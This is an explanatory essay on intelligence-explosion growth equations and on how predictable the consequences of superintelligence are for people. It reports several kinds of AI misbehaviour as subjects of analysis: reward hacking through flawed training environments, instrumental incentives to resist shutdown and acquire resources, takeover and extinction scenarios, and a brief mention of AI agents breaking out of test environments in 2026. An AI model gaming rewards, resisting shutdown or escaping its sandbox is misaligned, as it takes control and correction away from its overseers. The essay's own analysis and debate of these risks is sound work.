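How suddenly AI could change the world depends partly on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Economists and AI researchers have described this feedback with growth equations, and in some of them AI ability becomes infinite less than two years after machines take over AI research. Hardly anyone expects that to happen, but the equations show which assumptions lead to extremely fast growth, and people can measure some of the quantities involved.

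### How an equation produces a date

Let A be the ability of AI systems on some scale, and suppose that the speed at which A grows depends only on A. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a positive constant and the exponent p describes the strength of the feedback. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which it grows. If p is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles that speed.

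To solve the equation, we move everything that contains A to one side and integrate from the starting value A₀. When p is 1, the solution is A = A₀e^(kt), which is exponential growth. For any other p it is

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

If p is less than 1, the right-hand side rises steadily and A grows as a power of time. With p = ½, for example, the square root of A rises linearly, so A grows roughly as the square of time. Any exponential eventually overtakes it.

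If p is greater than 1, the term (1−p)kt is negative and the right-hand side shrinks steadily. The left-hand side is now 1 divided by a positive power of A, so when the right-hand side reaches zero, A is infinite. This happens at the time

T = 1 / ((p−1)g)

where g is the initial growth rate, kA₀^(p−1). With p = 2 and g = 10 percent per step, this gives the 10 steps of the earlier hyperbolic example.

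Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−1), so the doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total.

### Faster than exponential, but always finite

Feedback can take forms other than a power of A. Ord considers the general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. A takes a time of dA/f(A) to grow by a small amount dA, so the time it takes to grow from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. There is a singular point exactly when this integral is finite.

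When f(A) = A log A, the relative growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. The time A takes to reach a given value is found by integrating 1/(A log A), which gives log(log A). This has no upper limit, so A passes every finite value but never becomes infinite in finite time. Climbing from 10 to 10^100 takes 4.6 units of time, and climbing from there to 10^(10^100) takes another 226. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), the doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil preferred. A slightly stronger feedback, f(A) = A(log A)², does have a singular point, which A reaches in only 0.43 units of time when it starts from 10.

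Ord suggests how A log A might arise. If A is the number of AI researchers and each gains a little from the others' work, one researcher's contribution might grow with log A. He admits that the balance is delicate, and any duplicated work or increase in difficulty could upset it.

Rising growth rates are not enough to produce a singular point. Suppose AI ability, A, grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Without an assumption about the form of f, measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth leads to a singular point, because the integral runs to infinity.

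### From research effort to the returns ratio

Recent models get the exponent from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this theory new ideas come from research effort, and they get harder to find as knowledge grows. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software with the equation

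dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the research effort. The parameter λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Jones took it to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays constant and β is 1, each doubling of quality halves its growth rate.

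In most industries better products do not produce more researchers, so β eventually wins unless the number of people doing research keeps growing. Full automation of AI research would change this. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. Putting that into the equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β. It is greater than 1 when λ is greater than β, or in other words when the returns ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

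If the ratio is r, doubling the research effort multiplies software quality by 2^r over a long period. With r = 1.4, one doubling of effort leads to 1.4 doublings of software quality and therefore of the AI workforce, so the process accelerates. With r = 0.7, each round adds less than the one before, and the growth rate falls.

The weak step is assuming that E is proportional to A. This is reasonable when better software only makes existing AI researchers cheaper to run. When the software makes them more capable, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in the same proportion, which they call "potentially questionable". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first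 GPT model. If no number of students could, cheaper AI researchers would help less than the standard model implies and more capable ones would help more. The paper's own model uses separate quantities for the share of research tasks that AI can do and how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power.

### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. This follows from the equation if quality has been growing at a steady rate, because effort must then have grown just fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty. If quality grew at 60 percent a year and effort at 40 percent, for example, r would be 1.5.

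Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. Software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, which puts r above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), counted the people who had published papers in each of three subfields. Their central estimates of r, as reported by Chan and colleagues, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1.

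The biggest difficulty is computing power, which grew very quickly over the same years. Some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from running experiments with more of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones otherwise. During a software explosion the stock of chips would stay roughly fixed, so r would probably be lower than the historical figures.

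The correction could be large enough to reverse the result. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the input to AI research and researchers for the remaining third, the returns to adding researchers alone fall about threefold. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6. Whether a correction of this size is right depends on how large useful experiments have to be. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion if they have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers already learn a good deal about large models from very small ones, and AI systems might get better at this.

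Other errors push the estimates down. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. Counting authors could bias r in either direction, depending on how broadly someone defines the field.

Economists have tested these equations against growth of a few percent a year. An explosion would be far outside that range, so more of the same data would not show whether the equations still hold there. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring research returns away from steady growth among the remaining tasks. For now the evidence makes a value above 1 plausible, but it would not be surprising if better data put it below 1.

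### A singular point seventeen months away

Averaging the central estimates for the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The returns ratio is then about 1.39, and the exponent p is also 1.39, nearly the same number only because β happens to be close to 1. Software improvements have recently been doubling the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, which corresponds to continuous growth of 15.4 percent a month. The formula for the singular point gives

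T = 1 / (0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 17 months

This is the figure in Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. It treats 4.5 months as the doubling time at the initial growth rate, so the first doubling really takes a little less, because growth speeds up along the way. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, the singular point comes after 19 months. Each doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before:

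| Doubling | Length | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.6 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.1 months |
| 9th | 16 days | 17.3 months |
| 20th | 19 hours | 18.9 months |
| All of them | – | 19.0 months |

Chan and colleagues also arrive at 17 months, but as the total time for the first nine doublings, which would have taken 40 months at the original pace. After those doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

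Neither group presents its figure as a forecast. Li and colleagues call their dates illustrations of theorems. Chan and colleagues write that real constraints make infinite progress impossible, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The calculation also assumes that machines do all the research from the first day, that r stays constant, and that researchers never run short of data or computing power.

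The value of λ is also suspicious. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but under Jones's theory it can at most double. Again, the most likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. A lower λ would not necessarily bring r below 1, since the same data would probably then give a lower β. But the date of the singular point depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, the singular point would be 23 months away.

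The example is also too slow because it starts at today's pace, assuming that replacing human researchers with machines makes no immediate difference. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, every day. In one test, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ only thousands. This assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and experiments would still have to share the same chips. But if automation made progress ten times as fast at the start, the formula would put the singular point less than two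 months away, before developers could finish a training run for a new leading model.

### The time one turn takes

That absurd result comes from using a differential equation, in which every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, AI systems have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether there is a singular point.

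His model advances in separate turns, each of which takes some time and adds something to A. It has a singular point if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times, added together over infinitely many turns, come to a finite total.
- The gains in A, added together over the same turns, grow without limit.

Each turn of the feedback loop adds a finite amount to A, so A can become infinite only after infinitely many turns. These can all finish before a given date only if their durations shrink fast enough. If they do, and the total gain has no limit, A will have passed every finite level by that date.

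However large the gains, there is no singular point if the turns shorten too slowly. Suppose the turns take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on units of time. More than 12,000 turns fit into the first ten units, but the total time still grows without limit, so there is no singular point even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A. Now suppose the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. All the turns together take about 101 units, and A grows without limit in that time, so there is a singular point.

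Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. It is the example that Yudkowsky later used, in which AI researchers run twice as fast after each doubling of computing speed, so the next doubling takes half as long:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the total time can be finite even if speed does not double with each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, all the generations together still take about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

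All of this requires the generation time to approach zero. Suppose instead that no turn can take less than three months, roughly the length of a training run for a leading model today:

| Doublings completed | Solomonoff's example | With a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 36 months | 36 months |
| 4 | 45 months | 45 months |
| 5 | 46.5 months | 48 months |
| 10 | 47.95 months | 63 months |
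| 20 | 2 minutes before 48 months | 93 months |
| Infinitely many | 48 months | never |

The three-month minimum makes no difference for the first four doublings. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth with no singular point. Growth is still very fast. Ten years brings 29 doublings, a more than 500-million-fold increase, compared with five doublings at the original pace.

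Li and colleagues proved a similar result for the equation with λ and β. In their version, a new idea adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay, but immediately makes further ideas harder to find. Any delay removes the singular point for every value of r. Growth can still be faster than exponential. With a delay of three months and r = 1.39, the logarithm of A, and so the number of times A has doubled, eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof applies only if all the feedback is delayed, so it does not cover a system in which some improvements take effect at once.

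Some feedback loops are almost immediate. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, whereas better methods for the main training run take months to take effect, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different model. In its model, once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how much it can accelerate, and increasing difficulty may later end the acceleration.

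Developers may be able to shorten the cycle. Forethought notes that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past and could continue to do so. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again. These methods could greatly reduce the minimum cycle time, and growth could then be very fast despite the theorem. With a minimum of one day, Solomonoff's example would reach about a thousand times its original speed before the minimum took effect, then double every day, growing a billionfold in the next month.

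### Adding chance

Research progresses less smoothly than these equations do, so Li and colleagues replace steady growth with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as A rises, at a rate that depends on λ − β. If r is above 1, A is certain to become infinite at some finite date, though the model gives a distribution of possible dates instead of a single one. If r is 1 or less, A never becomes infinite.

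How wide the distribution is depends on the size of the improvements. For λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and the same initial growth rate as before, the results are:

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average date | 90 percent range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically none |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
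| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Lucky and unlucky waits cancel out when progress consists of many small steps, but if there are only a few big ones, one long wait can delay everything, especially near the beginning. Nobody has measured the typical size of an improvement, and Li and colleagues admit that it has no direct counterpart in the data. Real improvements also vary in size, which makes the date harder to predict than if they were all equal, even if the average date is the same.

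As the date approaches, the forecast's error shrinks in days but not as a share of the time remaining, even if the forecaster knows r exactly. This is because, after each improvement, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. If every improvement doubles A, the expected time remaining is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the 90 percent range always runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is about two to seven months when a doubling takes a month, and two to seven weeks when it takes a week.

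In the same version of the model, a response that takes twelve months to prepare must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time. The example starts at 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day would have a 14 percent chance of coming too late.

The singular point is at 1/((λ−β)g), so the wait is very long if λ − β is very small. A difference of 0.39 gives 17 months, 0.039 gives about 14 years, and 0.0039 gives about 139 years. If a forecaster cannot rule out differences arbitrarily close to zero, the very long waits make the average wait infinite, even assuming that r is above 1 and the singular point is certain to come.

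Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to one of the intervals for r, 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for a singular point is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 percent chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7 percent chance that it exceeds ten. An average date from a model like this would be uninformative, so a forecaster should give the median, the spread and the chance that there is no singular point.

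Even in the equations, whether growth reaches a singular point depends on what people assign the AI researchers to work on, as well as on r. If people assigned a fixed half of the workforce to something else, such as safety research, the singular point would be about 2.6 times as far away but would not disappear. Assigning a share that rises with ability could remove it. In the example, taking 47 percent of the workforce off capabilities research once A has grown tenfold, and 85 percent once it has grown a thousandfold, is enough to make the growth an ordinary exponential.

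### Feedback through chips and money

The calculations so far allow only software to improve. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models several fields of research with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

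Suppose, as a simplified case, that machines do all the research on both software and chips, and that the returns ratio is 0.6 in each field, too low for either to sustain an acceleration alone. Doubling research effort in both would produce 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance. Since the size of the AI workforce depends on the product of the two, it would double 1.2 times, and growth would accelerate. An estimate of r below 1 for software would therefore rule out an explosion driven by software alone, but not one that also involved hardware.

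In the paper's simulation, which uses recent trends in AI progress, machines do all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other fields. The model reaches a singular point within six years. Tasks that machines cannot do slow the process but do not prevent this result if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much they would hold back the rest.

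Ord's theorem rules out a minimum generation time in any model with a singular point. This omission is serious for chips because new factories take years to build. The six-year figure is therefore better evidence that modest automation outside software could add a lot to the feedback than it is of any particular event in the sixth year.

### What happens before infinity

Whether an infinite value of A is absurd depends on what A measures. Suppose A is the average number of tasks an AI system completes between mistakes. A system that is right 99 percent of the time makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks, and one that is right 99.99 percent of the time about once in 10,000. If the system reached perfect accuracy, A would be infinite, but only because the system had stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where a singularity in an early set of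 equations turned out to result from the choice of coordinates. He gives the same warning about a popular measure from the evaluation organisation METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. A system with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable on that kind of computer task but might still be poor at learning or at original work.

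For quantities that cannot be infinite, such as the number of AI researchers a given set of chips can run, the singular point is only where the equation breaks down. A minimum generation time or a limit on software efficiency might constrain growth before then. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible first.

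Ord describes a scenario with both kinds of limit. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As machines take over the research, each turn of the loop gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the turns cannot get shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches a ceiling. An equation with a singular point might describe the period of rising growth rates very well but would be wrong about the stages after it.

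Using a model that includes limits to efficiency, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in a single year. Even if automation only made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, AI developers would get through a decade of progress every year, which would be hard to cope with.

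## How much can be known about the consequences for humanity

Growth equations don't describe what would happen to people, and Vinge thought nobody could know this in advance. His claim that the future after the singularity is unknowable combines several kinds of ignorance. The evidence for each is different, and people may be able to reduce some of them.

### Four kinds of ignorance

One kind of ignorance concerns particular acts, which nobody can fully foresee without being as intelligent as the agent. How much an observer misses depends on the situation. A beginner can predict a chess champion's next move perfectly when only one move is legal, but very poorly when there are thirty. People already live with this kind of ignorance when they have surgery, since most patients don't know what the surgeon will do next but do know what the surgeon is trying to achieve.

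People may not even know what an AI system's aims are. Developers learn what a trained system is inclined to do largely by watching it. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, including tricks that nobody meant to reward. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the AI company Anthropic has thousands of these practice environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A more intelligent system's aims are not necessarily harder to know, since people can misjudge those of a simple system and might one day understand those of a brilliant one.

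Change could also come too fast for people to follow, even if they could have understood each step. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this measure had been improving about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already warned that people were finding AI increasingly hard to understand and control. How much a faster pace limits foresight is a matter of degree. A forecaster who can see five years ahead would see six months ahead if everything started to happen ten times as fast. People also differ in how fast a change they can follow. Alexander Chislenko, a commentator in the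 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, thought that most people already could not follow what was going on.

Finally, people's models of society might stop applying. A model in which households live mainly on wages would fail if machines did most of the work. A theory of politics that assumes governments need their citizens' labour and taxes might fail soon afterwards. Other models would still apply. Chips, for example, would presumably still cost more when more buyers wanted them. A forecaster would have to check each model's assumptions, since there is no reason to expect all the models to fail at the same time.

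Each of these problems can occur without the others. An AI might cure a disease by a method no doctor could follow, even though everyone knew what it was trying to do. Or AI systems might take over the economy slowly enough for everyone to watch, while their aims remained unclear.

In the 1998 debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that complete unpredictability would be a strong claim. A forecaster who finds some outcomes more likely than others can already predict something. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but it was a good bet. Bostrom added that if nobody could know anything about life after the singularity, trying to make it go well would be pointless, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. This is a reason to hope the claim is false, but it is not evidence against it. It does show that people who campaign for a safe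 singularity cannot consistently believe that its consequences are completely unknowable.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky's best-known reply to Vinge is that someone can predict an outcome without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. A person playing chess against a world champion cannot predict the champion's moves, but can be very confident that the champion will win.

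The Elo rating system shows how confident the prediction can be. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, their expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−D/400) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
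| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

As the gap in skill between two players grows, the weaker player gets worse at predicting the stronger one's moves but better at predicting who will win. If the same is true of superintelligence, some of its consequences should be easier to forecast than the outcome of a struggle between equals.

The prediction depends on knowing that the champion wants to win. A champion playing a small child may prefer to lose, and then the formula gives the wrong answer even though the ratings are accurate. Applied to AI, the argument shows that a much more intelligent system would probably get what it wanted. Whether that would be good for people depends on what it wanted, and the chess comparison provides no evidence about that. Unlike chess players, the system and people need not be opponents.

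Chess also begins with equal forces and involves no luck. A champion who gave up a queen and both rooks could easily lose to a decent amateur, and a superintelligence that controlled only a text window might be in a similar position. If a coin toss decided half of all games, even a perfect player would score only 0.75 on average, equivalent to a rating gap of about 190 Elo points. Wars and markets involve a good deal of luck, so intelligence might bring a smaller advantage in them than in chess. But a chess player has to choose from a known list of legal moves, while in the real world a more intelligent agent can look for moves that its opponents do not know exist.

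### What physics and economics still rule out

Nielsen thought that forecasters could make progress by excluding possibilities. Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity implies that a faster-than-light signal could carry messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no machine will ever send such a signal. In 1982, physicists needed only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore learn about the limits of future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Nielsen admitted that these limits were perhaps not very interesting. The limit on signal speed, for example, does not show whether there will still be elections, and Nielsen was unsure how much could be said about institutions.

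Hanson's case for understanding the new minds starts from a distinction in the theory of language and computation between systems that can express only a narrow range of ideas and general systems that can represent almost anything. Goldfish cannot understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. Since people can think abstractly, Hanson saw no reason why someone could not explain a superhuman mind to them. He also noted that groups already understand and manage things too complicated for any one member. He expected a view of the future that "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than Vinge's opaque wall.

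This is a good reply to the claim that people could never understand a greater mind, but understanding takes time. At the million-to-one speed ratio that Vinge imagined, a machine does about 2,700 years' worth of human thinking in a day. Even if it could compress its conclusions a thousandfold, a person would need about 2.7 years to follow a day's work. Damien Sullivan agreed with Hanson that any human-level mind could understand a greater one, but added the condition "given time and data", and people might have neither in a fast transition.

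Max More argued on economic grounds that the effects of superintelligence would be gradual. However clever a superintelligence was, it would need money and people's cooperation to change the world, so it would have to work largely at the pace of slower organisations. It would also have to wait for experiments to finish. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which change sped up impressively but people could still follow it. He acknowledged that a single superintelligence would have to hire people, whereas millions of copies could supply much of one another's labour and perhaps run whole companies.

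Competition makes some behaviour predictable even when nobody understands the competitors. If a machine can do a job for a dollar an hour, competing employers will not pay a person much more than that for the same work, however the machine thinks. This prediction assumes that property and contracts still exist and that there are many competitors, but Bostrom suspected that there might be only one.

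### Bostrom's answer

Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, thought it unfortunate in 1998 that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He offered a few predictions, including that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Bostrom's main argument was that people would create the superintelligent minds and could choose what they valued. Since a superintelligence would be very good at making the world match its values, someone who knew those values would know roughly where history was heading. Bostrom imagined a fairly small number of "tracks", one for each set of values that influential people might plausibly choose. Each track would lead to a world that suited those values as well as possible.

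He acknowledged that even if we knew a machine's goal was to create as much pleasure as possible, we would not know what arrangement of matter would achieve it, or what living in that world would be like. In that sense, we might be able to predict the future without being able to imagine it.

The more serious problem is the assumption that people will choose a superintelligence's aims. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He thought one that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches was implausible only because it was hard to see why anyone would build it. Modern training makes it much easier to imagine how such a system could be built, because developers choose the training tasks and rewards but not the aims that result. The flawed practice environments at Anthropic are a small example of the kind of mistake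 Bostrom set aside. His argument still shows that the future would be more predictable if developers learned to control what their systems want.

### What different aims have in common

Some predictions may be possible even if nobody knows the machine's aims. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged, improve its own abilities and acquire resources. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to compose music both need computers and electricity, and neither can succeed if somebody switches it off. Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and combined it with the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.

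Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version in 2021. Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and reach any of nine others. If its preferences among the ten states are completely random, staying on is the better choice nine times in ten. The more options a machine keeps open by staying on, the larger this fraction gets.

However, developers do not pick a system's preferences at random. They can train it to accept being switched off, and the example gives no reason to think they must fail. The example also assumes that the machine has settled preferences about the distant future and plans to satisfy them. A system that answers a question and stops might have no use for more resources.

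Even when the reasoning applies, it identifies only what would be useful to the machine, which may differ from what the machine will do. Taking resources from people may be riskier than trading with them, but only while people can put up a fight, so this protection weakens as the gap in ability widens. Bostrom warned that knowing these shared means does not make a superintelligence's behaviour easy to predict, because it might pursue them in ways that nobody has thought of. The argument is most useful as a warning against assuming that a powerful system with unknown aims will leave people's resources alone just because it is not hostile to people.

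### The outcomes futurists describe

The first bad outcome Vinge considered was human extinction. He added Drexler's remark that governments with such technology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens. Yet he thought extinction might not be the scariest possibility. A world run by superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of about human ability, for instance as parts of larger ones. Some of these, perhaps the closest thing left to people, might be very humanlike but have a single-minded devotion that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era".

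At the other end of Vinge's list, humans become their own successors. Those who prefer to stay as they are are treated kindly, and may even be given the impression that they are in charge. Anyone can live as long as the universe lasts. Even this outcome made Vinge uneasy. He thought that after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed size would resemble a tape on repeat. A mind that kept growing would avoid this, but might eventually feel little connection with the person it used to be.

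Yudkowsky has predicted both the best and the worst outcomes at different times. In 1998 he argued that the singularity would be a good thing because minds more intelligent than ours would be better at working out what is truly good and more likely to act on it. He later rejected this argument, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He expected a superintelligence to get its way in both periods, but his forecast reversed because he changed his view of what it would want.

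People might also lose their standing without anyone attacking them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments have looked after people partly because they depended on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in these roles one at a time, institutions would have less reason to serve them, and no single step would look like a takeover. The argument resembles Drexler's remark but does not require a superintelligence or a sudden change. It is weaker where people keep legal control, since pensioners do well in many countries without being needed as workers, although they do have votes and relatives who work.

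Hanson's forecast is more favourable to people with savings. If the economy doubled every three months and an investment kept pace with it, $1,000 would become about $1 million in two and a half years. Someone who owned nothing and could no longer sell their labour would get no share of this growth, except through charity or taxes.

Participants in the 1998 debate also proposed milder outcomes. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that a small group might pass beyond everyone else's horizon while most of humanity barely noticed. Nielsen suggested that superintelligent machines might occupy a niche that people do not use, much as people and bacteria can both be considered the dominant species on Earth. This is less reassuring if Omohundro is right that nearly all such machines would seek more energy and materials, which people also need.

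Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so that the minds in charge are still in some sense human. Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children and was content for them to take over. The physical events might look much the same in both accounts, but Kurzweil and Moravec differ on who counts as "us". That is a question about values, and forecasting can't settle it.

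Altman expects AI to bring abundance. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes a December 2026 podcast in which he predicted cures for ailments such as the common cold and said that people looking back in 20 or 30 years would not believe how bad life is now. He added that gross domestic product (GDP) might fall while the quality of life rose. If prices fell by 90 percent and people bought five times as much, they would spend half as much money, so GDP in current prices would fall, but GDP adjusted for price changes should rise. Altman admitted that experts disagree about how much AI can speed up biology, where experiments are slow and data are limited. Abundance is compatible with some of the darker outcomes, because a very rich society can still leave most people with no say in how it is run.

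### What researchers expect

Surveys show that AI researchers are hopeful on the whole, but many take the risk of disaster seriously. In late 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues ran the largest survey so far with detailed questions about outcomes. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, about 15 percent of those they contacted. About 68 percent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely good one.

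The wording of the question strongly affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting specifically from a failure to control AI systems, the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The answers are therefore better evidence of how worried researchers are than of the actual probability.

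Estimates also depend on who is asked. In the earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, people who had attended conferences on general AI gave an average chance of 24 percent for an extremely bad outcome, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 8 percent. The gap was proportionally wider in a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with excellent records at predicting shorter-term events gave 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is some reason to trust a forecaster, but it may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

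The public is much less optimistic about AI than the experts are. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 other adults in the United States. It found that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Experts know more about the technology, but many earn their living from it, and knowing how to train a model does not make someone an authority on how societies react. All these answers date from before 2026, when AI progress sped up and companies' AI agents broke out of their test environments.

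### Limiting AI so that prediction stays possible

If people cannot foresee what a much more intelligent system would do, they can try not to build one until they understand more. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something like this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Stephen Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman said the limits could rise as human abilities grew and confidence in safety measures increased.

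Altman's reason, given in the December podcast, is that he wants AI to stay close enough to human ability that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He added that things people cannot understand may also be harder to control. His view fits Hanson's fog much better than Vinge's wall. Vinge expected foresight to fail once the first greater-than-human mind appeared, while Altman treats it as something that fades as the gap between AI and human ability widens, and that people could preserve by keeping the gap small.

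To enforce such a limit, companies need a way to measure ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If it gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N, its loss, or log-perplexity, is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

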